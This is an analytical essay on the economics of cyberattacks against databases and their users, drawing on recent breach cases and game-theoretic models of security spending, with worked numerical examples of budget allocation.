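Snowflake is a company that stores other companies' data. Between February and October 2024, thieves used stolen logins to enter the databases of at least 165 of its customers, according to the US Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* (2026). They took billions of records, including call histories, bank details and passport numbers, and threatened to publish them.

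At least 79.7 percent of the accounts the thieves used had "prior credential exposure", according to the security firm Mandiant, quoted by TechTarget. Password-stealing software had collected most of the logins, in some cases as early as 2020. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reported that the infected computers did not belong to Snowflake. In the 2017 game, a capability expires after one round, but a stolen password can work for years if nobody changes it.

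The affected accounts did not require a second login step. Snowflake has since made one compulsory for every account, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026). This solved the commitment problem of separate users, who might each have preferred the easier login.

These thefts can be modelled as attacks on either users or databases. The companies were users of Snowflake, each responsible for its own logins, but each login gave access to a database about other people. The thefts affected at least 100 million people. The thieves received over $2.5 million in ransom, or about 2.5 cents per person, and the companies lost over $9.5 million, or about 10 cents per person. A game model that valued a database at even a dollar per record would have greatly overestimated the thieves' income.

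#### From a database to its users

Criminals bribed customer service agents at Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, to steal customer data and demanded $20 million, which the company refused to pay (Fortune, 2025). A later Fortune report (2025) said that the thieves took the data of over 69,000 customers, and that criminals used it to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade people to hand over their cryptocurrency.

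Coinbase estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers. That is about $2,600 to $5,800 for each customer whose data the thieves took, tens of thousands of times the companies' loss per person in the Snowflake thefts. The Snowflake figure leaves out what individuals lost, but the comparison suggests that stealing a small file about people who hold easily transferred money can do more damage than stealing a huge file of call records.

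Stolen data also gives the thief a second source of income if the company refuses to pay. For a phisher, the extra value of each record is

(success rate with the record − success rate without it) × gain per victim

Suppose a phisher takes $1,000 from each victim, and that stolen records raise the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Each record is then worth $4, and a file on a million customers is worth $4 million before the cost of contacting them. If a delay on large transfers halved both success rates, the file would be worth $2 million. Better protection for users therefore also makes the database less valuable to the attacker, whereas in the 2017 game it can only push the attacker towards the database.

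#### From one database to the next

In 2025, a group of thieves exported large amounts of data from companies' accounts at Salesforce, which provides customer-record software. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys, including some for Snowflake, according to Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software and the groups that use it. Google's investigators judged that collecting logins was the thieves' main purpose. A database with no valuable customer records may still be worth attacking for the passwords and keys it contains. An administrator can make it less useful to such thieves by keeping passwords out of customer service notes and replacing any that may have leaked.

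### What breach and fraud statistics count

In Verizon's data, phishing and abused logins together account for 29 percent of breaches, almost as many as software flaws do. In attacks that start this way, the attacker goes through a user to reach the database.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83 percent of compromises in the second half of 2025 to stolen or misused identities, and describes a move from phishing emails to phone calls. The figure is higher than Verizon's, probably in part because cloud providers maintain much of the underlying software and in part because Google's category is broader. Neither source gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, because both leave out failed attempts.

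Americans reported over $20 billion in losses to cybercrime in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before, according to the Justice Department. This total covers every kind of cybercrime, so we can't tell from it whether attacks on databases or on users cause greater losses. The rise may also reflect a greater willingness to report.

Separate counts also hide the links between attacks. In a case like Coinbase's, a breach count includes one incident, while a fraud count includes each loss that a customer reports. Someone who compared the two totals would attribute the customers' losses to phishing, even though the phishing relied on stolen data. The Snowflake companies' $9.5 million is less than 0.05% of the national total, but any later losses to their customers would appear elsewhere in that total or not at all.

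Incident counts probably understate attacks on individuals more than they understate attacks on databases, because many countries require companies to report data breaches, while customers who lose money can choose whether to tell anyone. However, a company may have no reliable figure for what a breach cost its customers, and a company that pays a ransom has reasons to keep the amount quiet.

### Whether database thieves face heavier punishment

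Cui and colleagues gave failed attacks on the database a heavier penalty because they expected such crimes to attract more attention. The Snowflake prosecutions fit that view. Canadian police arrested Connor Moucka, one of the thieves, on 30 October 2024, within nine months of the first thefts, according to an August report from Krebs on Security (2026). Authorities in Canada, Australia, Spain, Ukraine and Turkey helped the American investigators.

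Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026. In September, a judge sentenced a second member of the group, the American soldier Cameron Wagenius, to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 to victims.

Two convictions can't show that database thieves run a greater risk than phishers, because nobody knows how many of either escape. Punishment looks rare overall. Since 2020, the Justice Department's computer crime section has convicted over 180 people, some of them for intellectual property crimes, and won court orders to return over $350 million to victims. That sum is less than 2 percent of the losses Americans reported in 2025 alone, although other prosecutors also handle such cases.

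A small risk of conviction may deter a thief who fears prison. Moucka personally obtained at least $495,000. A thief who expected that much, and thought a prison sentence as bad as losing $5 million, would not attempt the theft if the chance of conviction were above about 10 percent.

In the 2017 game, only a failed attack on the database carries the penalty, but prosecutors charged these thieves over successful attacks. If every attack on the database carried an expected penalty of $1, whether or not it succeeded, the administrator could make the search for a capability unprofitable by using enhanced security 50 percent of the time instead of 61 percent. Law enforcement sometimes punishes the first step as well. The Justice Department obtained a guilty plea from a Romanian who had sold access to networks, including one at an Oregon state government office.

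#### When nobody knows who attacked

Punishment deters only if investigators can identify the attacker. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a defender who may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or blame the wrong attacker. They had conflicts between states in mind, but note the defender could also be a judge who wants to punish only the guilty. In their model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts away from the others, who then attack more too.

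Better detection alone can lead to more attacks. Suppose police act only when they are more than half sure who is responsible. Of ten alarms that point to one gang, eight are correct, so the police act. A new detection system then picks up eight attacks by a rival gang that look just the same. Now only eight of the 18 alarms are correct, so the police hold back and both gangs have less to fear. Baliga and colleagues proved that deterrence improves if the defender detects more attacks and can also tell who carried them out.

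#### What thieves do after a crackdown

Arrests may lead other thieves to change targets instead of giving up. The Salesforce thefts came the year after the Snowflake arrests, and the thieves looked for Snowflake access keys, so this may be threat shifting. But investigators track the two groups under different names, and the second may simply have found a new opportunity. Prosecutors say that a man who helped Wagenius with the extortion had pleaded guilty in 2019 to running a network of hijacked computers. If so, an earlier conviction had not kept him out of crime, though one case is weak evidence about offenders in general. To measure the effect of enforcement, researchers would need to track attacks on both databases and users before and after arrests, and compare them with attacks in places or on services that the arrests did not affect.

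### More attempts with AI

AI may let attackers make many more attempts, each different from the last. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) calculates how much extra defence this would require. If an attacker has to get past n independent defences, and each fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N. With ten defences that each fail half the time, a single attempt succeeds about 0.1 percent of the time, and 1,000 attempts give a 62 percent chance of at least one success. Ten more defences bring that back down to about 0.1 percent. But attackers who learn from failure, and keep open every defence they have beaten, would fail only about ten times on average before getting past the original ten, so the administrator has to detect them during those attempts.

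These results come from a model, not from measurements of AI attacks. They are more encouraging for a database behind many independent defences than for one that a single employee's login can open, since a stolen login may bypass most of the defences at once. AI could also remove the cost of researching each victim, which in Herley's account keeps personalised phishing from reaching millions of people. Lohn points out that phishers still have to wait for people to respond, so greater speed should help them less. Defenders can also add delays, for example by requiring a person to approve large data transfers.

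## From game models to security budgets, 2014 to 2026

Security managers buy products and staff hours, not "enhanced security 61 percent of the time", and many of these purchases protect both the database and its users. Since 2014, researchers have worked on turning game models into spending plans, and field trials have tested whether phishing training, one of the most common purchases, works.

### A game for each control

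Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, in *Game Theory Meets Information Security Management* (2014), began by modelling how to allocate administrators' time. In their example, a spam filter stops 60 percent of junk email when unattended and 90 percent when an administrator looks after it. If a successful attack costs 100, the administrator's attention reduces the expected loss from 40 to 10. Two administrators can cover two of four targets at a time, which makes six possible pairs, and the equilibrium gives the share of time to spend on each pair.

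Panaousis and colleagues proposed a similar method for money in the same year, and Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, analysed it in detail. They had small and medium-sized companies in mind, which face attackers with ready-made tools bought online. A control is one protective measure, such as malware defence, that a company can install at several levels. For each control, the manager chooses a level and the attacker chooses a target. The company's loss is

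loss = impact × threat × (1 − efficacy) + indirect cost

Impact is the damage from a successful attack, threat reflects how often attackers try, and efficacy is the share of attacks that the control stops. Indirect costs include slower systems, retraining and lower morale. The purchase price comes in later. (The paper's printed formulas subtract the indirect cost, but its text describes a sum.)

Suppose a company can check its staff's logins loosely or strictly. Strict checks cut the damage from a database attack from 10 to 3, but they don't affect phishing of customers, which does 4 in damage. They also slow the staff down, which is a loss of 2.

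| Company's loss | Attack on the database | Attack on users |
|---|---|---|
| Loose checks | 10 | 4 |
| Strict checks | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

If the attacker gains whatever the company loses, the company should use strict checks 86 percent of the time. It then loses 5.7 on average whichever target the attacker picks. The indirect cost doesn't affect this percentage, because it is the same for both targets. But if that cost were above 7, loose checks would be better against either attack, and the company should never use strict ones.

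Fielder and colleagues suggest treating such a percentage as a share of devices, with the strictest protection on the most sensitive ones. This makes the result usable but departs from the game, in which the attacker can't tell where the strict checks are.

### Choosing a set of controls

The manager next picks one solution for each control, which may be to leave it out, and keeps the total price within the budget. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker who has to pack the most useful things into a bag of limited size. The manager tries to minimise the damage at the worst-protected target, where an attacker can do most harm. If several sets of solutions do equally well, the manager takes the cheapest.

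In another invented example, an attack would cause damage of 10 at an unprotected database and 6 among unprotected users. Three controls are available:

- database monitoring costs 3 and prevents 50 percent of the damage to the database
- an email filter costs 2 and prevents 20 percent of the damage to the database and 50 percent of the damage to users
- a second login step costs 4 and prevents 30 percent and 40 percent

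| Controls | Price | Damage at the database | Damage to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and filter | 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Monitoring and login step | 7 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Filter and login step | 6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

A company with a budget of 7 should buy the cheapest pair of controls and leave the rest unspent. The other two pairs result in lower total damage (5.6 instead of 6.0), but each leaves one target worth more to the attacker. The table adds up the effects of the controls, as Fielder and colleagues' formula does, which overstates the protection when two controls stop the same attacks.

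### Three ways to spend the same budget

Fielder and colleagues compared this combined method with two simpler ones. In the pure game, the company randomises among all the packages of controls it can afford. Pure optimisation solves the knapsack problem without any games and uses only whole levels of each control. The case study covered twelve common software flaws and seven controls from a widely used list by SANS, a security training organisation. Buying every control at its highest level cost 82 units.

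The pure game generally left the least damage at the weakest target when budgets were small, but only the combined method fully protected every target when budgets were larger. With indirect costs set to zero, the combined method and pure optimisation gave identical results, and the pure game did at least as well.

The methods also differed in how easy their advice was to follow. For a budget of 18, the pure game recommended a random mixture of four packages, one with a probability of 0.1 percent. The combined method recommended a single package with strong malware defence and basic versions of three other controls. Pure optimisation could have chosen the same package, but picked a different one because of indirect costs. Fielder and colleagues worry that managers would misapply the complex mixtures the pure game might produce in a larger company.

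The combined method did well with large budgets partly because the comparison counted only the damage at the weakest target and left out indirect costs. The other two methods reject a control if its indirect cost is greater than its benefit. A company whose staff lose hours to strict security might accept a little more damage to avoid that. The case study therefore shows that the combined method gives strong protection and simple advice, but not that it minimises a company's total costs.

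### Targeted and opportunistic attacks

In *Economics of information security investment in the case of concurrent heterogeneous attacks*, Huang and Behara (2013) divided a fixed budget between defences against targeted attacks and defences against opportunistic ones. They derived the chance of a breach from the theory of scale-free networks, in which a few points have very many connections.

Huang and Behara found that a company with a limited budget should spend most or all of it defending against one kind of attack. It should focus on defending against targeted attacks if its systems are highly connected and relatively open and the possible loss is large compared with the budget. A company with a small security budget and millions of customer records may well fit that description.

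Concentration makes sense when half the spending on a defence gives much less than half the protection. Suppose two kinds of attack each cause a loss of 10, and one unit of spending against either prevents 10 percent of its loss while two units prevent 50 percent. A company with two units saves 2 by splitting them and 5 by concentrating them. But this advice applies when attackers act independently. A single attacker who can see the defences would choose whatever the company had neglected.

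*Game of information security investment* also distinguishes the two kinds of attack and finds that the best spending level differs between them. In that model, some risks are not worth defending against, and a company should not raise its spending in proportion to the possible loss.

### Prevention or recovery

Money spent on keeping attackers out is not available for cleaning up after them. Paarporn and Xu, in *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests* (2024), modelled this choice for a group of computers. For a single computer, the expected cost is

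A / (A + P) × v × (1 + e / (b + R))

A is the attacker's resources, P is the spending on prevention and R is the spending on recovery. The first fraction is the chance that the attack succeeds. The bracket is the average time to recovery, where b is the recovery resources the company already has and e is how much recovery depends on resources. Each unit of time under the attacker's control costs v.

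Paarporn and Xu proved that the defender should spend nothing on recovery against a sufficiently weak attacker, everything on recovery against a sufficiently strong one, and something in between otherwise. Their formula gives the following amounts for a company with a budget of 10 and an e of 4:

| Attacker's resources | Recovery spending if b is 1 | Recovery spending if b is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 0 |
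| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

A company with few existing recovery resources should spend on recovery even when the attacker is weak, because prevention never reduces the chance of a successful attack to zero. In Paarporn and Xu's example with three computers, about a quarter of the budget goes to recovery against a very weak attacker.

The model measures damage by how long the attacker controls a computer. This measure fits an attack that stops a company from working but not the theft of data, a limitation shared by Farhang and Grossklags' model. The case for prevention at a customer database is therefore stronger than the table suggests.

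In *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals*, Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025) added alarms that sometimes miss an attack or go off when there is none. They found that a company with better alarms should spend more on prevention and less on recovery. If one of ten computers is infected and the company doesn't know which, it has to spread its recovery money over all ten. A reliable alarm lets it spend on just the infected one, so it can keep less in reserve. The numerical solutions show the same pattern and are better evidence than the proof, which covers only what happens after an alarm.

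Alarms were most useful against attacks that were unlikely but plausible. In an example with two computers, the benefit peaked when one computer's chance of infection was about 10 percent. The attacker in this model puts a fixed effort into each computer, so the result doesn't account for threat shifting.

### Crime data in a Colonel Blotto game

Benkő and colleagues used crime statistics and other public data to set the parameters of two Colonel Blotto games about deception. In one, a country divides its prevention efforts among five kinds of fraud, each treated as a battlefield. The size of each battlefield depends on how many respondents to a 2022 survey had encountered that fraud in the past year. The survey covered 4,200 people in Hungary, Finland and the United States, and messages that impersonated a company or government office were the most common fraud in all three countries, at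 20, 26 and 32 percent respectively.

The country gets 5, 10 or 15 defending troops, depending on how much it spends on cybersecurity. The number of attacking troops depends on how attractive the country is to criminals. It faces more attackers if its people are wealthy, use the internet and social media a lot, and speak a widely spoken language, and if its official security measures are weak.

| Country | Defending troops | Attacking troops | Best plan's chance of winning | Main feature of the best plan |
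|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 5 | 12 | 12% | Give up on impersonation and defend against smaller frauds |
| Finland | 15 | 11 | 74% | Defend against impersonation as well as smaller frauds |
| United States | 15 | 16 | 25% | Leave impersonation nearly undefended |

Each chance is the share of all possible attacking plans that the country's plan would beat. The calculation gives foolish attacks as much weight as clever ones, so the plans are not equilibrium strategies. An attacker who knew that the United States had left its largest battlefield nearly undefended could win it with very few troops. The advice also depends on the assumption that losing any battlefield is equally harmful. The survey counted people who had encountered fraud, whether or not they had lost money.

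The other game covers five real organisations, which Benkő and colleagues anonymised. Its battlefields are eight kinds of deception, including tricking customers, misusing employees' accounts and impersonating suppliers. The researchers used public information to rate each kind from 0 to 3 for the share of staff exposed and from 1 to 4 for the possible damage. These ratings are their judgements, not crime data. The researchers then calculated an approximate equilibrium.

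| Organisation | Defending troops | Attacking troops | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity distributor | 15 | 16 | Spend slightly more or improve security management |
| Wood processor | 5 | 10 | At least double the defence |
| International insurer | 20 | 19 | Keep spending the same |
| Think tank | 10 | 12 | Spend slightly more, train staff and appoint a security chief |
| Municipal service | 12 | 16 | Spend 40 to 50 percent more |

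The insurer wins six of the eight battlefields on average and leaves the two less critical ones undefended. The electricity distributor concentrates on deceived customers, physical intruders, false authorities and the manipulation of key operators. Benkő and colleagues report that these four battlefields have a total value of 13, against 14 for the four where the attacker is stronger, and conclude that the attacker can do more harm. But the values in their table add up to 14 for the distributor and 13 for the attacker. Even if their sums were right, a one-point difference on a rough scale would be weak support for their conclusion.

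In all five cases, the number of defending troops equals the percentage of the IT budget that goes to security. A wood processor and an insurer that both spent 10 percent would have the same defence, even if one budget were a thousand times larger.

Benkő and colleagues acknowledge that their surveys may be biased and that public data may be too coarse for business use. Their game has one united attacker, both sides choose only once, and the side with more troops always wins a battlefield. It also assumes that training costs the same for every employee and that success on one battlefield doesn't help on another, although real attackers often use what they learned in an earlier attack. A company could improve the inputs with its own data, but it would still need to know how much protection a given sum buys.

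### What the money buys

#### Phishing training

The best evidence on phishing training comes from a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed ten simulated phishing emails that the organisation sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message.

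Training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more, since 1 or 2 percent of recipients fell for some messages and more than 30 percent fell for others. Ho and colleagues also found no link between how recently people had completed the organisation's compulsory annual course and how often they clicked.

One reason is that few people received much training. In a typical simulation, only about 10 percent clicked and so saw the training page. More than half of visits to the page lasted less than 10 seconds, and fewer than 24 percent of users completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a later message, but they may already have been more careful.

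Earlier results were mixed. Many laboratory studies found that training helped, as did several studies in real organisations, though some of these had no control group. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which Lain and colleagues found that trained employees did worse than untrained ones. In a later, smaller study, the same group found a small benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing again worked just as well.

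Even a real fall in clicks may do little to protect a central database. If 1,000 employees receive a phishing email and the share who click falls from 10 to 8 percent, about 80 still click, and the attacker may need only one of them. In attacks on customers, where each click exposes only that customer's account, the same fall would prevent a fifth of the losses. But customers have less reason than employees to complete training.

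#### Logins, encryption and deletion

A stronger login method can make a stolen password insufficient for logging in, though it doesn't stop people from clicking phishing links. The lack of a second login step clearly mattered in the Snowflake thefts, but the case doesn't show what share of attacks such a step stops. Some methods are still vulnerable to phishing, because a phisher can ask for the customer's one-time code as well as the password.

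Encryption makes a copied file useless to a thief without the key. It helps much less against an intruder who logs in as an employee, because the system decrypts records for any authorised account. The value of encryption therefore depends on how thieves are likely to get in.

Deleting old records reduces what a thief can copy, whatever route the thief takes. If a company deletes 30 percent of its records, a thief can copy 30 percent fewer. The loss may fall by less than 30 percent if the deleted records held outdated details of former customers, or if a ransom demand doesn't depend on the size of the file.

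### A worked budget

An invented company has $400,000 a year to spend. It faces a 5 percent chance each year of a database theft that would cost it $20 million. Phishers also break into 2,000 customers' accounts a year, and the company repays an average loss of $300 for each. Its expected losses are therefore $1 million from database theft and $600,000 from phishing. Four measures are available, with assumed prices and effects:

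| Measure | Price per year | Assumed effect | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old records | $100,000 | 30% lower loss from a database theft | $300,000 |
| Encrypt records and monitor access | $300,000 | Half the chance of a database theft | $350,000 |
| Stronger customer logins | $300,000 | 80% fewer account thefts | $480,000 |
| Phishing training for staff | $100,000 | 3% fewer database thefts | $21,000 |

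The savings from encryption and training assume that the company has already deleted old records, which reduces the loss from a theft to $14 million. The figure for training is generous because it assumes that phishing starts 16 percent of database thefts, the same share as for breaches in Verizon's data, and that training prevents a fifth of those thefts.

Deletion is the best value and leaves $300,000. If attackers do not react, the company should spend it on protecting customer logins, which saves $130,000 more than encryption. But some of the phishers who can no longer get into accounts may attack the database instead. Their effect on the yearly chance of a theft is the least certain input, because it depends on the plans and skills of people the company can't observe. Each percentage point they add to that chance costs the company $140,000.

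The table shows the yearly benefit of each choice minus its price. The percentages are the chance of a database theft after the company has strengthened customer logins, not counting any effect of encryption.

| Yearly chance of a database theft | Logins | Encryption | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% (no threat shifting) | $180,000 | $50,000 | $230,000 |
| 5.5% | $110,000 | $50,000 | $195,000 |
| 5.93% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $165,000 |
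| 6.5% | −$30,000 | $50,000 | $125,000 |
| 8.0% | −$240,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

The recommendation changes from logins to encryption when the annual chance of a theft reaches 5.93 percent. That is a change from one theft every 20 years to one every 17, which no company could detect in its own records. The case for a larger budget is more robust, because buying both measures is better than buying either one until the annual chance of a theft reaches about 7.6 percent.

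Threat shifting can also work in the opposite direction. If encryption drove thieves towards users and account thefts rose by 10 percent, the threshold for reversing the recommendation would rise to 6.36 percent. If thieves wanted the records mainly for phishing, stronger logins would make the database less attractive, and the chance of a database theft could fall below 5 percent.

Two other inputs can change which defence is better, even without threat shifting. Encryption becomes the better choice if stronger logins stop fewer than 58 percent of account thefts instead of 80 percent, or if the company repays only half of what customers lose and ignores the rest. In the second case, the combined loss of the company and its customers has not changed.

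### Wrong inputs and imperfect attackers

Small errors can affect how much a company should spend as well as what it should buy. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, added to Gordon and Loeb's model an attacker who sees the company's defences and decides how many attempts to make. If each attempt costs c and a success is worth G, the attacker stays away once the chance of success per attempt is at or below

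1 − e^(−c/G)

In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, an attempted theft has a 75 percent chance of success before the company spends anything on protection. A theft costs the company 10 and gains the attacker 10. Each attempt costs the attacker 1, and each unit of protection costs the company 1. The company does best to spend 6.88, which lowers the chance of success per attempt to 9.5 percent and deters the attacker. Under the formula for a fixed threat, it would spend only 1.74.

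If a unit of protection cost 1.5 instead, the best spending would be about 8 at an initial chance of 60 percent but less than 0.5 at 70 percent. Somewhere between the two, deterrence becomes too expensive, and the company does better to accept most attacks. A manager who can't distinguish 60 percent from 70 therefore won't know whether to spend a lot or almost nothing.

Modellers have several answers to the objection that nobody knows the attacker's payoffs. One is a proof by Fielder and colleagues that their equilibrium stays the same if the attacker gains only a fixed fraction of what the company loses, for example by selling stolen data for a tenth of its value. But the fraction has to be the same for every target, which is doubtful for a database and its users. The Snowflake thieves received about a quarter of what the companies lost, while a phisher who empties an account may keep nearly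 all the money.

In the example of loose and strict login checks, suppose the attacker's gain equals only a quarter of the damage to the database but all of the damage to users. The database is then worth at most 2.5 to the attacker, and users are worth 4. The attacker therefore always chooses users, and the share of the time that the company should use strict checks falls from 86 percent to zero.

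Fielder and colleagues also respond to the criticism that their percentages are falsely precise, describing them as advice for a manager to interpret. They accept that a simple plan may protect a company better than a theoretically superior one that staff can't follow. This is reasonable, but a manager still needs to know how much the inputs can change before the advice changes.

The remaining objection is that real attackers don't calculate, as the experiments with volunteers showed. Fielder and colleagues answered this in their 2014 paper by proving that the equilibrium defence is also a minimax strategy, meaning one that minimises the most the attacker can gain. They call this defence optimal against any attacker, which goes too far. With the equilibrium defence in the original example of login checks, the company loses an average of 5.7 whatever the attacker does. If the attacker always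 phished customers out of habit, loose checks would reduce the loss to 4. The company would then lose 1.7 more with the equilibrium defence, but it would be protected if the attacker switched to the database.
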